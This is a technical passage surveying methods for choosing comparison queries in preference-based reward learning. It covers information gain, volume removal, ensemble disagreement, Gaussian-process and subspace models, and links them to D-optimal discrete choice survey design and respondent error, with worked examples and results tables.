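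The flaw also weakens the theory behind the rule. The theory guarantees how much volume the answers remove, relative to the best possible sequence of queries, when queries are chosen one at a time. But ten comparisons of a route with itself would remove 99.9% of the volume without teaching the robot anything.

### Information gain

Information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights, is much older than preference-based reinforcement learning. Dennis Lindley proposed it for scientific experiments in 1956, and David MacKay applied it to selecting training data in 1992.

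The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an answer with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The direct calculation would compare the entropy of the weights before and after each possible answer. Bıyık and colleagues use an equivalent form that is easier to calculate because it involves only the entropy of answers:

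information gain = h(P) − average of h(p(w)).

Here h(P) is the entropy of the predicted answer, which is high when the robot cannot predict what the person will say. The average of h(p(w)) is the entropy that would remain if the weights were known, and it comes entirely from response error. A good query therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

Suppose again that the delivery robot's weights are equally likely to be (1, 2) or (3, 1).

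| Difference vector z | Chance of A, weights (1, 2) | Chance of A, weights (3, 1) | Expected volume removed | Entropy of predicted answer | Expected entropy given weights | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.075, −0.1) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| (0.75, −1) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| (1, −1) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
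| (0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Volume removal rates the top three queries equally, although one is useless, another is nearly useless and the third gives almost a quarter of a bit of information. Information gain is highest for (1, −1), which volume removal ranks fourth. The answer to (1, −1) is slightly easier to predict than the answer to (0.75, −1), but people with weights of (3, 1) answer it much more consistently.

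Some researchers score queries only by the entropy of the predicted answer, h(P), and call this entropy sampling. For comparisons, it always ranks queries in the same order as volume removal and so has the same flaw, because both scores depend only on how close P is to one half.

To calculate information gain, software draws sets of weights from the current distribution, works out p(w) for each, and averages. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 sets of weights and a candidate pool of 500,000 random comparisons. The computing time grows in the same way as for volume removal, so the better rule takes no longer to run.

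The best sequence of queries is generally too hard to compute, so the robot can instead choose the most informative query at each step. Bıyık and colleagues bound how much information this loses for a finite candidate pool, ignoring sampling errors. Choosing one query at a time gives at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if the robot asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. That is at least 63% of the information with the same number of questions and 95% with three times as many. Unlike the guarantee for volume removal, this one applies to information, which is the quantity we care about.

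### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated settings: an abstract system with six state variables, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. In each setting, they simulated 100 people with randomly drawn weights and logit response errors. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which ignores the overall size of the weights.

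The simulated people made many mistakes. The researchers scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 and gave each simulated person a weight vector of length 1. If the features were uncorrelated, these simulated people would pick the worse of two random trajectories about 28% of the time.

Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four settings. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially in the early queries, but only slightly fewer than random queries did. Adding an "about equal" answer improved volume removal, because comparing a trajectory with itself was then no longer optimal, but information gain still performed better. It also performed better in the three settings where the researchers searched over all possible control inputs instead of a fixed pool.

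In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, and people found the information-gain questions easier. For the two simulations, the researchers then showed people the best trajectory according to each learned reward function. People significantly preferred the trajectory from the reward function learned through information gain.

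These results are strong evidence against volume removal, since the theory, the simulations and the user study all support this conclusion. They are much weaker evidence of how many questions information gain saves compared with random selection. The user study had no random questions, and in the simulations the researchers compared random questions only on how many wrong answers they drew.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

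A weighted sum of features cannot represent a preference for a moderate speed, because it is always highest at one end of the range. Roboticists can add more features, such as the distance from a preferred speed, but they must already know roughly what people want.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) modeled the reward function as a Gaussian process. This model assumes that the rewards of any set of trajectories have a joint normal distribution, in which trajectories with similar features have strongly correlated rewards. When someone chooses a trajectory, the model raises its reward estimates for similar trajectories and leaves those for dissimilar ones almost unchanged. The researchers set the reward of one arbitrary reference point to zero to fix the overall level of the rewards.

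Information gain is convenient to calculate in this model. Let the reward difference between two alternatives have mean m and variance s² under current beliefs, and let ν² be the variance of the response error in the comparison. With normally distributed errors, the gain is

h(Φ(m/√(ν² + s²))) − average of h(Φ(d/ν)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is a draw from the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The average has a simple approximate formula because h(Φ(x)) is close to exp(−x²/(π ln 2)). The software therefore needs only two numbers for each candidate, as in the ellipsoidal method, and does not have to sample whole reward functions.

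The researchers tested the method with ten people who taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf. Each person privately scored eight targets from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods, and five random comparisons as a test.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
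|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The weighted sum could learn only whether to hit left or right and hard or softly, so its best shot was always near the edge of the robot's range. Random questions with a model that could represent the preferences led to better shots than carefully chosen questions with the weighted sum.

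The difference between active and random questions was statistically significant, but the test was small. Ten people answered five test questions each, so 74% and 62% correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The shot ratings are more persuasive because they measure what the robot was supposed to learn.

In simulations, the models also learned faster from active questions than from random ones, but the researchers warn that this result depends on the test set. Most random trajectories in their simulators are dull, with the car shuffling back and forth or the tossing robot missing its object, so they built a test set of varied trajectories. They note that random questions could match or beat active ones on a test set full of dull trajectories, because random training questions are mostly about dull trajectories too.

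Gaussian processes become slow when there are many features, and someone still has to choose the features. A neural network can learn its own features from raw observations, so researchers who wanted robots to learn complex behaviour needed query selection rules that worked with neural networks.

### Ensemble disagreement

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural reward models for simulated robots and Atari games on people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. They calculated a clip's reward by summing the network's outputs for each moment in it, and fitted the network with the logit model, assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

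The system chose its queries with an ensemble of three networks. Each network trained on a different random resample of the answers, so that their predictions would vary. The system collected about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, asked each network to predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance. If a fraction f of the networks predicts that A will win, the variance of their votes is

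f(1 − f).

The disagreement score is zero when the networks agree and highest when they split evenly. Networks trained on the same answers should agree about anything those answers have settled.

Christiano and colleagues tested the disagreement rule by replacing it with random selection and leaving everything else unchanged. They ran this comparison on simulated robotics tasks, with 700 artificial labels per run, and on Atari games, with 5,500. Choosing queries by disagreement did not reliably help, and they reported that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They called the rule a crude approximation, suggested that choosing queries by the expected value of their information would be better, and left that for later work.

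Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, had a larger effect, and the system often learned badly. In the game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Early comparisons cover only the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, so the reward model has to extrapolate to everything the agent does later. Keeping the candidate pool up to date therefore seems to have mattered more than ranking the candidates within it.

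The researchers also had little financial reason to save labels. They estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so better query selection could have cut the total by slightly more than half at most.

The master's thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* set out to explain these mixed results. It concludes that active selection beats random selection only under certain conditions, which depend strongly on the environment and task.

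Ensembles nevertheless became the standard tool. In 2021 Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel used one in PEBBLE, a method that needs less human feedback because it relabels old experience whenever the reward model changes. Lee and others also published B-Pref, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, that year. More recently, *AERO* (2026) applies ensemble disagreement to online feedback for language models.

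### Disagreement or information gain?

An ensemble can also estimate information gain. Each network gives a probability that A will win, and these probabilities replace p(w) in the formula. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared this method with disagreement and random selection. They drew their queries from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and the agent had to learn from the same recordings without trying any actions itself.

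They first found that many of the standard tests for this kind of learning were unsuitable. When the recordings came from an expert, agents often did just as well with a reward of zero everywhere, because they copied the expert. The researchers therefore focused on five tasks in which the reward mattered. The next table shows the agents' scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is learning from the true reward. The labels came from the true reward and contained no errors.

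| Task | Random queries | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |
| Average | 87 | 98 | 102 |

Shin and colleagues recommend disagreement because it was best in three of the five tasks. They also write that it beat random queries in all five, but in their results it scored 21 points lower than random queries in the traffic task. Information gain has a higher average than disagreement only because of the kitchen task. Scores in that task were so low that small changes look large after rescaling; even the agent trained on the true reward originally scored just 0.3. With three runs per task, the data do not show which of the two rules is better.

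The ranking also depended on the algorithm that turned the reward into behaviour. With a second algorithm, disagreement did worse than random queries in both mazes, scoring 55 against 87 in the small one and 33 against 41 in the medium one. Information gain scored 100 in the small maze and 115 in the medium one.

Prediction accuracy is a cleaner measure of the reward model because it does not depend on that algorithm. After five rounds of queries, the models correctly predicted an average of 83% of new comparisons across six tasks with random queries, 85% with disagreement and 84% with information gain. After ten rounds, the figures were 86%, 91% and 91%. Active selection therefore cut the error rate by about a third compared with random queries, but only once the ensemble had learned enough to make useful distinctions.

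In a pilot study, six people each labelled 100 comparisons in the medium maze, and the researchers trained models on 15 of each person's answers. Random selection scored 119.8 on average, disagreement 117.3 and information gain 116.8, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers, random selection and disagreement both scored about 122.5, and information gain fell to 103.6. They argue that a pool of 100 comparisons leaves little room to choose well. This is plausible, but the evidence in this work that active selection helps still comes from artificial labels.

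Vote variance and information gain can score the same query very differently. For the delivery robot, a model with weights (1, 2) and another with weights (3, 1) predict different winners on the nearly identical routes with z = (0.075, −0.1), so their votes show maximum disagreement. The information gain is only 0.003 bits, because both models predict nearly random answers. Votes are also a coarse measure. With three networks, the variance can only be 0 or 2/9, and the seven networks that Shin and colleagues used allow only four different values, so many queries in a large candidate pool will tie.

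A simple remedy is to use the variance of the predicted probabilities instead of the votes. This variance is 0.001 for the nearly identical routes and 0.094 for z = (1, −1). When the predictions are fairly close, information gain in bits is approximately this variance divided by 1.39 P(1 − P), so the two scores mostly agree, except that information gain ranks queries with easier-to-predict answers higher than the variance does.

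### Why an ensemble is not a posterior

A posterior distribution gives every possible reward function a probability, based on the prior and on how well that function fits the answers. An ensemble is a handful of reward functions that each fit the answers reasonably well. Training does not ensure that the differences between them match the uncertainty that remains after the answers.

Suppose that in the robot example every query so far has had z = (1, 1), which reveals only the sum of the two weights. If the prior treats the sum and the difference as independent, the answers leave our uncertainty about the difference unchanged.

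Suppose we train several simple models, each with two weights, by gradient descent. Every training step adds a multiple of (y − p)z to the weights, so the weights can only move along the direction (1, 1), and the difference between a model's two weights stays where it started. The models' predictions for z = (1, −1) therefore differ only as much as their random starting weights make them. If all the weights started near zero, every model will predict that the two routes are about equally good, and the robot will not ask the query it most needs. Resampling the answers makes no difference, because every answer has the same z. A penalty on large weights, which Christiano and colleagues also used, makes the problem worse by shrinking the difference towards zero in every model.

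Neural networks behave less predictably than this, and different starting values can lead them to quite different solutions. But the starting values still act as a prior that nobody chose deliberately. Networks with the same structure and data can also make the same mistake, which comparing their predictions won't reveal.

More networks would describe the uncertainty in more detail, but each one has to be trained. When selecting queries by disagreement, Shin and colleagues found a small improvement from three networks to seven and none from seven to fourteen. But they tested this on a hopping robot for which a constant reward worked as well as the true one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many networks a reward model needs.

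Dropout can replace an ensemble and needs less computation because it trains only one network. It switches off a random part of that network for each prediction and treats the varying predictions as if they came from different networks. In the five tasks in the table above, information gain averaged 102 with an ensemble but only 69 with dropout, below the 87 for random queries. The average for disagreement fell from 98 to 72. The choice between an ensemble and dropout therefore made far more difference than the choice between the two rules.

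### Tracking uncertainty in a subspace

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) return to a single normal distribution but restrict it to a small part of the network's parameter space. Their networks have two layers of 64 units. For a running robot with 17 observations, such a network has about 5,400 parameters, so a full covariance matrix would have 29 million entries. Earlier research had found that a network can often be trained to solve a task by adjusting far fewer numbers than it has parameters. Zhou and Biyik use 200 numbers, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

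The method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. Train one network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, and save its parameters at 200 points during training.
2. Find the directions in which the saved parameters varied most. Any network in the subspace is then θ = θ* + Bu, where θ* is the final trained network, B contains the directions, and u is a list of 200 coordinates.
3. Start with a normal distribution over u.
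4. Draw 100 networks from this distribution, use them to estimate the information gain of each candidate, and ask the best one.
5. Update the distribution with the answer, and return to step 4.

The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. It approximates the predicted choice probability p by a straight line around the current mean of u. Let g be the slope of that line, which is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two alternatives' reward gradients. If C is the covariance matrix and v an assumed measurement variance, the answer y moves the mean by

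Cg(y − p)/(g′Cg + v)

and reduces the covariance by Cgg′C/(g′Cg + v). The filter also adds a little uncertainty before each update, so that the network can keep learning. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain every network on all the answers so far.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each. They compared it with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, the Laplace approximation, and last-layer sampling. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around one trained network, and last-layer sampling draws random values for only the final layer's parameters. Roughly 5–15% of the artificial labels were wrong. For each method, the table shows how much better queries chosen by information gain performed than random ones, measured by the average log-likelihood of new answers over the course of learning.

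| How the method represents uncertainty | Improvement over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With active queries, the subspace method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, over 0.2 higher than dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about the same as last-layer sampling. It was about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as last-layer sampling. It kept its lead when every method used only five sampled networks, so the larger number of samples does not explain the result.

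But active query selection added almost nothing to the subspace method's performance, and the difference from random queries was not significant. The ensemble gained most from active selection because it learned so poorly from random queries. Combining the figures puts the subspace method with random queries about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. Switching from the ensemble to the subspace method would therefore have helped more than keeping the ensemble and choosing its queries actively.

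The selection rule still mattered somewhat. With disagreement or entropy sampling instead of information gain, the active versions of the two best methods, the subspace method and last-layer sampling, did not beat their random versions. Entropy sampling was the weakest rule overall, as we would expect, because its score cannot distinguish a person's response error from the robot's own uncertainty.

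The advantages shrank further in more realistic tests. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, no method predicted the answers well, and none learned more from active queries than from random ones. They suggest that these people had different preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent. When they trained agents on the learned rewards in the original 12 tasks, all five methods led to similar behaviour, even though some had predicted answers much better than others.

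## Comparing the two families of rules

Survey designers usually choose queries by D-error, while roboticists choose them by entropy, disagreement or information gain. For comparisons, all of these scores depend on m, the expected reward difference between the alternatives under current beliefs, and s, the standard deviation of that difference. A query is balanced if m is close to zero, and it tests something uncertain if s is large.

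### What each rule measures

The Fisher-based version of the ellipsoidal method picks the query with the highest p(1 − p)s², where p = σ(m). The same query has the highest value of

log(1 + p(1 − p)s²).

We can treat this as the D-criterion's score for a single query. The score rises with s and falls as m moves away from zero.

Utility balance depends only on m. The entropy of a single network's prediction also depends only on m, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes it among the ways to select pairs of robot movements. If the robot has a distribution over the weights, it can average the predicted probability over that distribution before calculating the entropy. Then s has some influence, because a wide distribution pulls the average probability towards one half. But for a balanced query, the average is one half whatever s is.

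Measures of disagreement differ in which predictions they compare. Liu and colleagues list the variance of the reward difference, s², which does not depend on m. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) use the variance of the models' votes, f(1 − f), where f is the share of models that give the first alternative the higher reward. If a large ensemble matches a normal belief, f = Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vote variance then depends only on the ratio of m to s, so it can be highest for nearly identical routes. The variance of the predicted probabilities, like information gain, depends on m and s separately.

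The comparison also covers Gaussian process rewards, for which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, calculate information gain from the same two numbers. For alternatives A and B,

s² = Var r(A) + Var r(B) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B)).

Two similar alternatives have strongly correlated rewards, so s is small even if the robot knows little about either of them.

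### Four queries on one scale

Suppose the delivery robot has four candidate queries. Query A compares two nearly identical routes, with m = 0 and s = 0.2. Query B also has m = 0, but s = 2, so one route is probably much better and the robot doesn't know which. In queries C and D, the robot expects the first route to be better, with m = 2 for C, m = 4 for D, and s = 3 for both.

The table shows twice the information gain, in nats instead of bits, so that we can compare it directly with the D-criterion.

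| Score | A (0, 0.2) | B (0, 2) | C (2, 3) | D (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the expected difference, bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction, bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Variance of the reward difference | 0.04 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Variance of votes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Variance of predicted probabilities | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
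| D-criterion, p taken at m | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| D-criterion, averaged over beliefs | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Twice the information gain | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Entropy gives A and B the same score, although B gives more than 40 times as much information. If the pool contained only A and D, both entropy rules and the vote variance would pick A, which gives almost no information, over D, which gives more than 35 times as much.

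Ranking queries by the variance of the reward difference makes the opposite mistake. It gives C and D the same score, although the answer to D is easier to predict and C gives 57% more information. This rule would be right if people gave numerical ratings instead of choices. If a rating equals the reward difference plus a normal error with constant variance ν², its information gain is exactly ½ log(1 + s²/ν²), which doesn't depend on m. Entropy sampling also works for such ratings because, as Houlsby and colleagues explain, constant noise adds the same entropy to every query and so doesn't affect the ranking.

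Query A scores lowest on both the D-criterion and information gain. B scores highest on the D-criterion, slightly above C, but C scores highest on information gain, about a quarter above B. D's score on the D-criterion is less than half its score on information gain.

### When information gain and D-optimality agree

The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. If beliefs are normal both before and after an answer, reducing the determinant and reducing entropy are therefore the same goal. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, use this to approximate information gain for logistic regression and similar models as

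½ log det(FC + I),

where F is the Fisher information in the new answers, C is the current covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. For a single comparison, F is p(1 − p)zz′ and the determinant is 1 + p(1 − p)z′Cz. Since z′Cz is s², the approximate information gain is exactly half the D-criterion's score.

The approximation is poor for query D mainly because it takes p at the expected difference. At that difference, which is 4, 98% of people would choose the first route. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, the chance is only 87%, because the true difference could easily be much smaller or even negative. An answer choosing the first route gives 0.07 bits of information about the weights, while one choosing the second gives 1.6 bits. Fisher information for a logit model is the same for both answers, so the score at m doesn't account for how much more the robot learns from the less likely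 answer.

Sauré and Vielma also derive a version that averages the Fisher-based score over the whole belief, again using only m and s. In the table, this version ranks the four queries in the same order as information gain, and its scores are within 7% of the information gain scores. Averaging therefore fixes most of the problem while keeping the D-criterion.

The two rules also become more similar as answers accumulate. If later answers reduced the standard deviation for D from 3 to 0.3, averaging over beliefs would raise its score by only about 4%, instead of more than doubling it. At the start, when beliefs are wide, the approximation can give impossible values. For a balanced query with s above about 3.5, it gives an information gain of more than one bit, the most an either-or answer can provide on average.

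Kirsch and Gal warn that the normal approximation can be arbitrarily bad when there is little data, or when a large network can fit the same answers in several quite different ways. These conditions are common early in reward learning, when choosing queries well helps most.

For a typical choice experiment, the difference between the rules seems small in practice. *Fast algorithms to generate individualized designs for the mixed logit choice model* (Crabbe, Akinc and Vandebroek, 2014) compared adaptive designs based on D-error with designs based on information gain and two related measures. These measures come from adaptive testing, where software picks exam questions to suit each student. In the paper's simulations, the information-based designs were as efficient as the D-error designs and much faster to compute.

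Information gain is faster to compute because it needs only the choice probabilities for the new query, since the current belief already reflects the earlier answers. For each candidate, the D-error method that Crabbe and colleagues tested needs the determinant of an information matrix that includes all the earlier queries, averaged over many possible weights. Crabbe and colleagues' formula for information gain is the same one that *Asking Easy Questions* used for robots several years later. With the two-number shortcut, D-error is also quick to compute for comparisons, so the speed advantage matters most for larger choice sets.

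### Composed and found alternatives

Both rules can rank a given list of candidates, but survey designers can also build new alternatives from known attributes. *Profile construction in experimental choice designs for mixed logit models*, for example, improves designs by relabelling, swapping and cycling attribute levels. A survey designer can do this with a price or a delivery time, but a roboticist can't take a recorded route and change only its distance from pedestrians. The streets might not allow such a route, and taking it would probably also change the robot's speed.

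*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) is a software library that collects the main selection rules and searches a predefined set of trajectories. Its reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in a choice experiment, so survey methods should transfer more easily here than to other robotics settings.

A poor candidate pool can slow learning far more than a poor selection rule. Suppose an untrained delivery robot has the same beliefs about the weights as in the ellipsoidal example, but has recorded only slow routes close to pedestrians, with both features between 0 and 0.2. The best comparison in this pool has z = (0.2, −0.2), for which p(1 − p)s² is 0.020, compared with 0.393 for the composed query (1, −1). The robot would need about 20 answers to comparisons from its own pool to reduce D-error as much as one answer to the composed query would.

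With some pools, we can't identify both weights, whichever rule we use to choose the queries. This happens, for example, if every increase in speed among the recorded routes comes with a proportional decrease in distance from pedestrians.

Researchers can sometimes compose trajectories too. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained a model to predict how an environment responds to actions, and then searched for a hypothetical trajectory τ that maximised

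J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here J is the value of asking about the trajectory, and p(τ) is its probability under the model. If λ is zero, the search can produce trajectories that people can't understand. If λ is very large, it produces only ordinary behaviour, from which the system learns little. A survey designer makes the same compromise by forbidding impossible products, but uses definite rules instead of a learned probability.

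The method used four versions of J, which favoured disagreement within an ensemble, high predicted reward, low predicted reward and novelty. In a navigation task, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. Agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. These results support composing alternatives when ordinary behaviour rarely shows what matters. However, the users were simulated, and they labelled behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing trajectories. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether real people would find the hypothetical trajectories harder to judge.

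### Known and learned features

In a choice experiment, a product's attributes stay the same throughout the study, so information from different answers adds up. But a neural network learns its own features, which change when it is retrained. The simplest remedy is to freeze every layer except the last. The final layer then computes a weighted sum of fixed features, so the logistic regression formulas apply. Kirsch and Gal point out that many active-learning methods for neural networks do this.

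The frozen version measures uncertainty only about the last layer's weights. When the rest of the network changes, the old covariance matrix refers to features the network no longer uses, so the software must recalculate it from all the earlier answers. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

A more serious problem arises when the network's features leave out something people care about. Suppose the robot's learned features record speed but not distance from pedestrians. Two equally fast routes then have z = 0, even if one passes much closer to people. Both m and s are zero, so information gain and the D-criterion give the query their lowest score. But 88% of people would choose the route farther from pedestrians, and their answers would show that the model is missing something. Random selection would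 sometimes pick this query, which is a good reason to keep some random queries.

Surveys can leave out important attributes too, but respondents don't usually see how the products differ on them. Recorded behaviour shows people all the differences at once, so a feature missing from the model can distort the other weights. If fast routes always pass close to pedestrians, about 73% of people reject the faster route in a comparison with z = (1, −1). A robot that records only speed would estimate the weight on speed as ln(27/73), or about −1, which implies that people dislike speed, although the true weight is +1. More answers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

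### When training changes the queries

The set of profiles a survey can show doesn't depend on the answers, even when an adaptive design chooses different profiles for each person. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the answers change the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the trajectories available for the next query. The system also needs different information at different stages of training, because the agent improves by comparing behaviours close to its current one.

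None of the scores in the table accounts for this. A query can have a large s because it shows behaviour that the agent abandoned long ago. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why queries that look informative often do little better than random ones. In a simple navigation task, they found that both random selection and ensemble disagreement often picked clips from places the agent no longer visited. Selecting from recent behaviour instead improved performance.

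The change is easy to make because the software only has to draw its candidates from a smaller store of recent trajectories. Hu and colleagues also tested a compromise in simulated walking and running tasks, taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history in the hope that older clips would include better behaviour. Performance fell. Their full method also gives recent experience more weight when training the agent, but this test changed only the source of the queries, so it is good evidence that the age of the candidates matters.

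Recent trajectories seem most suitable for queries when people keep giving feedback throughout training. If the reward model has to work without further feedback, its queries should cover a wider range of behaviour. Reddy and colleagues deliberately created hypothetical trajectories unlike the agent's ordinary behaviour, because they wanted a reward model that worked in new environments and could detect danger before the agent encountered it.

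The amount of behaviour in each query may also matter more than the selection rule. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, compared choosing pairs of clips at random with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. Choosing uncertain pairs helped modestly, but random selection achieved most of the possible performance. Clip length had a larger effect, possibly because reward differences add up over a clip. If the uncertain differences at each step were independent and similar in variance, making a clip four times as long would double the standard deviation of the total difference. But longer clips take longer to watch, so a fair comparison should count people's time as well as the number of queries.

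### Which techniques carry over

Methods that only score or select existing alternatives transfer well from surveys to reward learning, while methods that build new alternatives usually don't.

| Survey technique | Use in reward learning |
|---|---|
| Fisher information and the D-criterion | Works on feature differences, but needs recalculating when the features change |
| Averaging over a prior | Works if an ensemble or a set of sampled networks represents the uncertainty reasonably well |
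| Equivalence theorem | Can show that a design is the best possible for a fixed pool and fixed features, but not that the pool is good |
| Exchanging whole alternatives | Works with recorded trajectories as the list of candidates |
| Changing one attribute at a time | Needs a generator that can control each feature separately |
| Level balance and minimal overlap | Have no direct equivalent when features are continuous and learned |
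| Pilot study | Corresponds to the first round of answers, but becomes outdated as the agent changes |

The exchange algorithm needs one adjustment for language models. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the algorithm must either swap a response for another response to that prompt or replace the whole comparison.

Information gain also works in surveys, as the adaptive designs by Crabbe and colleagues show. Selecting recent behaviour has no obvious use in surveys, because the products stay the same while people answer. Survey designers could still borrow the idea behind it by concentrating on the products that a company might sell, instead of estimating every weight equally well.

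## How people answer: error, effort and disagreement

The logit model assumes that response error is equally large in every query, so the D-error calculated from it leaves out any extra error that intricate queries cause. People have to read the alternatives, notice how they differ and weigh the differences against each other. If a design with a low D-error makes this harder, people answer less consistently, and the design needs more respondents than its D-error implies.

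*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) examined 44 experiments on two product categories. The experiments varied the number of attributes and the size of the differences between levels. People answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose, regardless of the number of attributes. This relationship remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences in taste between people, which can otherwise look like inconsistency.

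### How much inconsistency cancels a gain

In a logit model, the scale μ measures how consistently people answer. One comparison gives information μ²p(1 − p)zz′ about the weights w, where z is the difference in attributes between the two options and p = σ(μ w·z) is the probability of choosing the first. If people split fairly evenly, p(1 − p) barely changes with μ, so the information is roughly proportional to μ². A design that needs a fraction s fewer respondents at the same μ therefore loses that advantage if μ falls by a fraction 1 − √(1 − s).

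| Respondents saved on paper | Fall in consistency that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 29% |

The savings that Huber and Zwerina calculated ranged from 10% to 50%, so a modest loss of consistency could cancel many of them.

The fall in consistency has to be larger when some answers are easy to predict. For the delivery robot, the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) each differ on both features and have a D-error of 5.31. The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each differ on one feature and have a D-error of 6.96, so they need 31% more respondents. Now suppose people answer the two-feature queries less consistently.

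| Consistency μ on two-feature queries | D-error of (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.31 |
| 0.9 | 5.61 |
| 0.8 | 6.12 |
| 0.7 | 6.95 |
| 0.6 | 8.32 |

The two designs are equally good at a consistency of 0.7. An even-split calculation would have put this point at 0.87. The figures differ because 95% of people originally gave the same answer to (1, 1), and extra error makes that answer less predictable.

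Uneven error within one questionnaire also causes bias. Suppose people answer (1, 0) with μ = 1 and (1, −1) with μ = 0.7. The first query gives the correct speed weight of 1. In the second, 33% choose A, which implies that the distance weight is only 0.7 higher than the speed weight. The estimated distance weight is therefore 1.7 instead of 2, and asking more people won't correct this bias.

### Evidence from health surveys

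Health economists ask people to choose between lives of different length and quality, and use the answers to value treatments. Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments with duration to model EQ-5D-5L health state preferences*, compared three designs for such a survey of the UK public. Each design contained 120 pairs of lives, and each person answered ten. Two designs used weights from an earlier UK survey that described health in the same way. One of these aimed for a low D-error, while the other adjusted the length of life in each pair so that 70% of people were expected to choose one life and 30% the other.

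| Design | Respondents | Standard errors of the health weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low D-error, assuming zero weights | 802 | 0.021–0.025 |
| Low D-error, using earlier weights | 800 | 0.039–0.049 |
| 70–30 splits, using earlier weights | 400 | 0.021–0.026 |

The D-error design with earlier weights had standard errors about twice as large as those of the other designs, although it should have been the most precise. To match their precision, it would have needed roughly three and a half times as many respondents as the zero-weight design and seven times as many as the 70–30 design.

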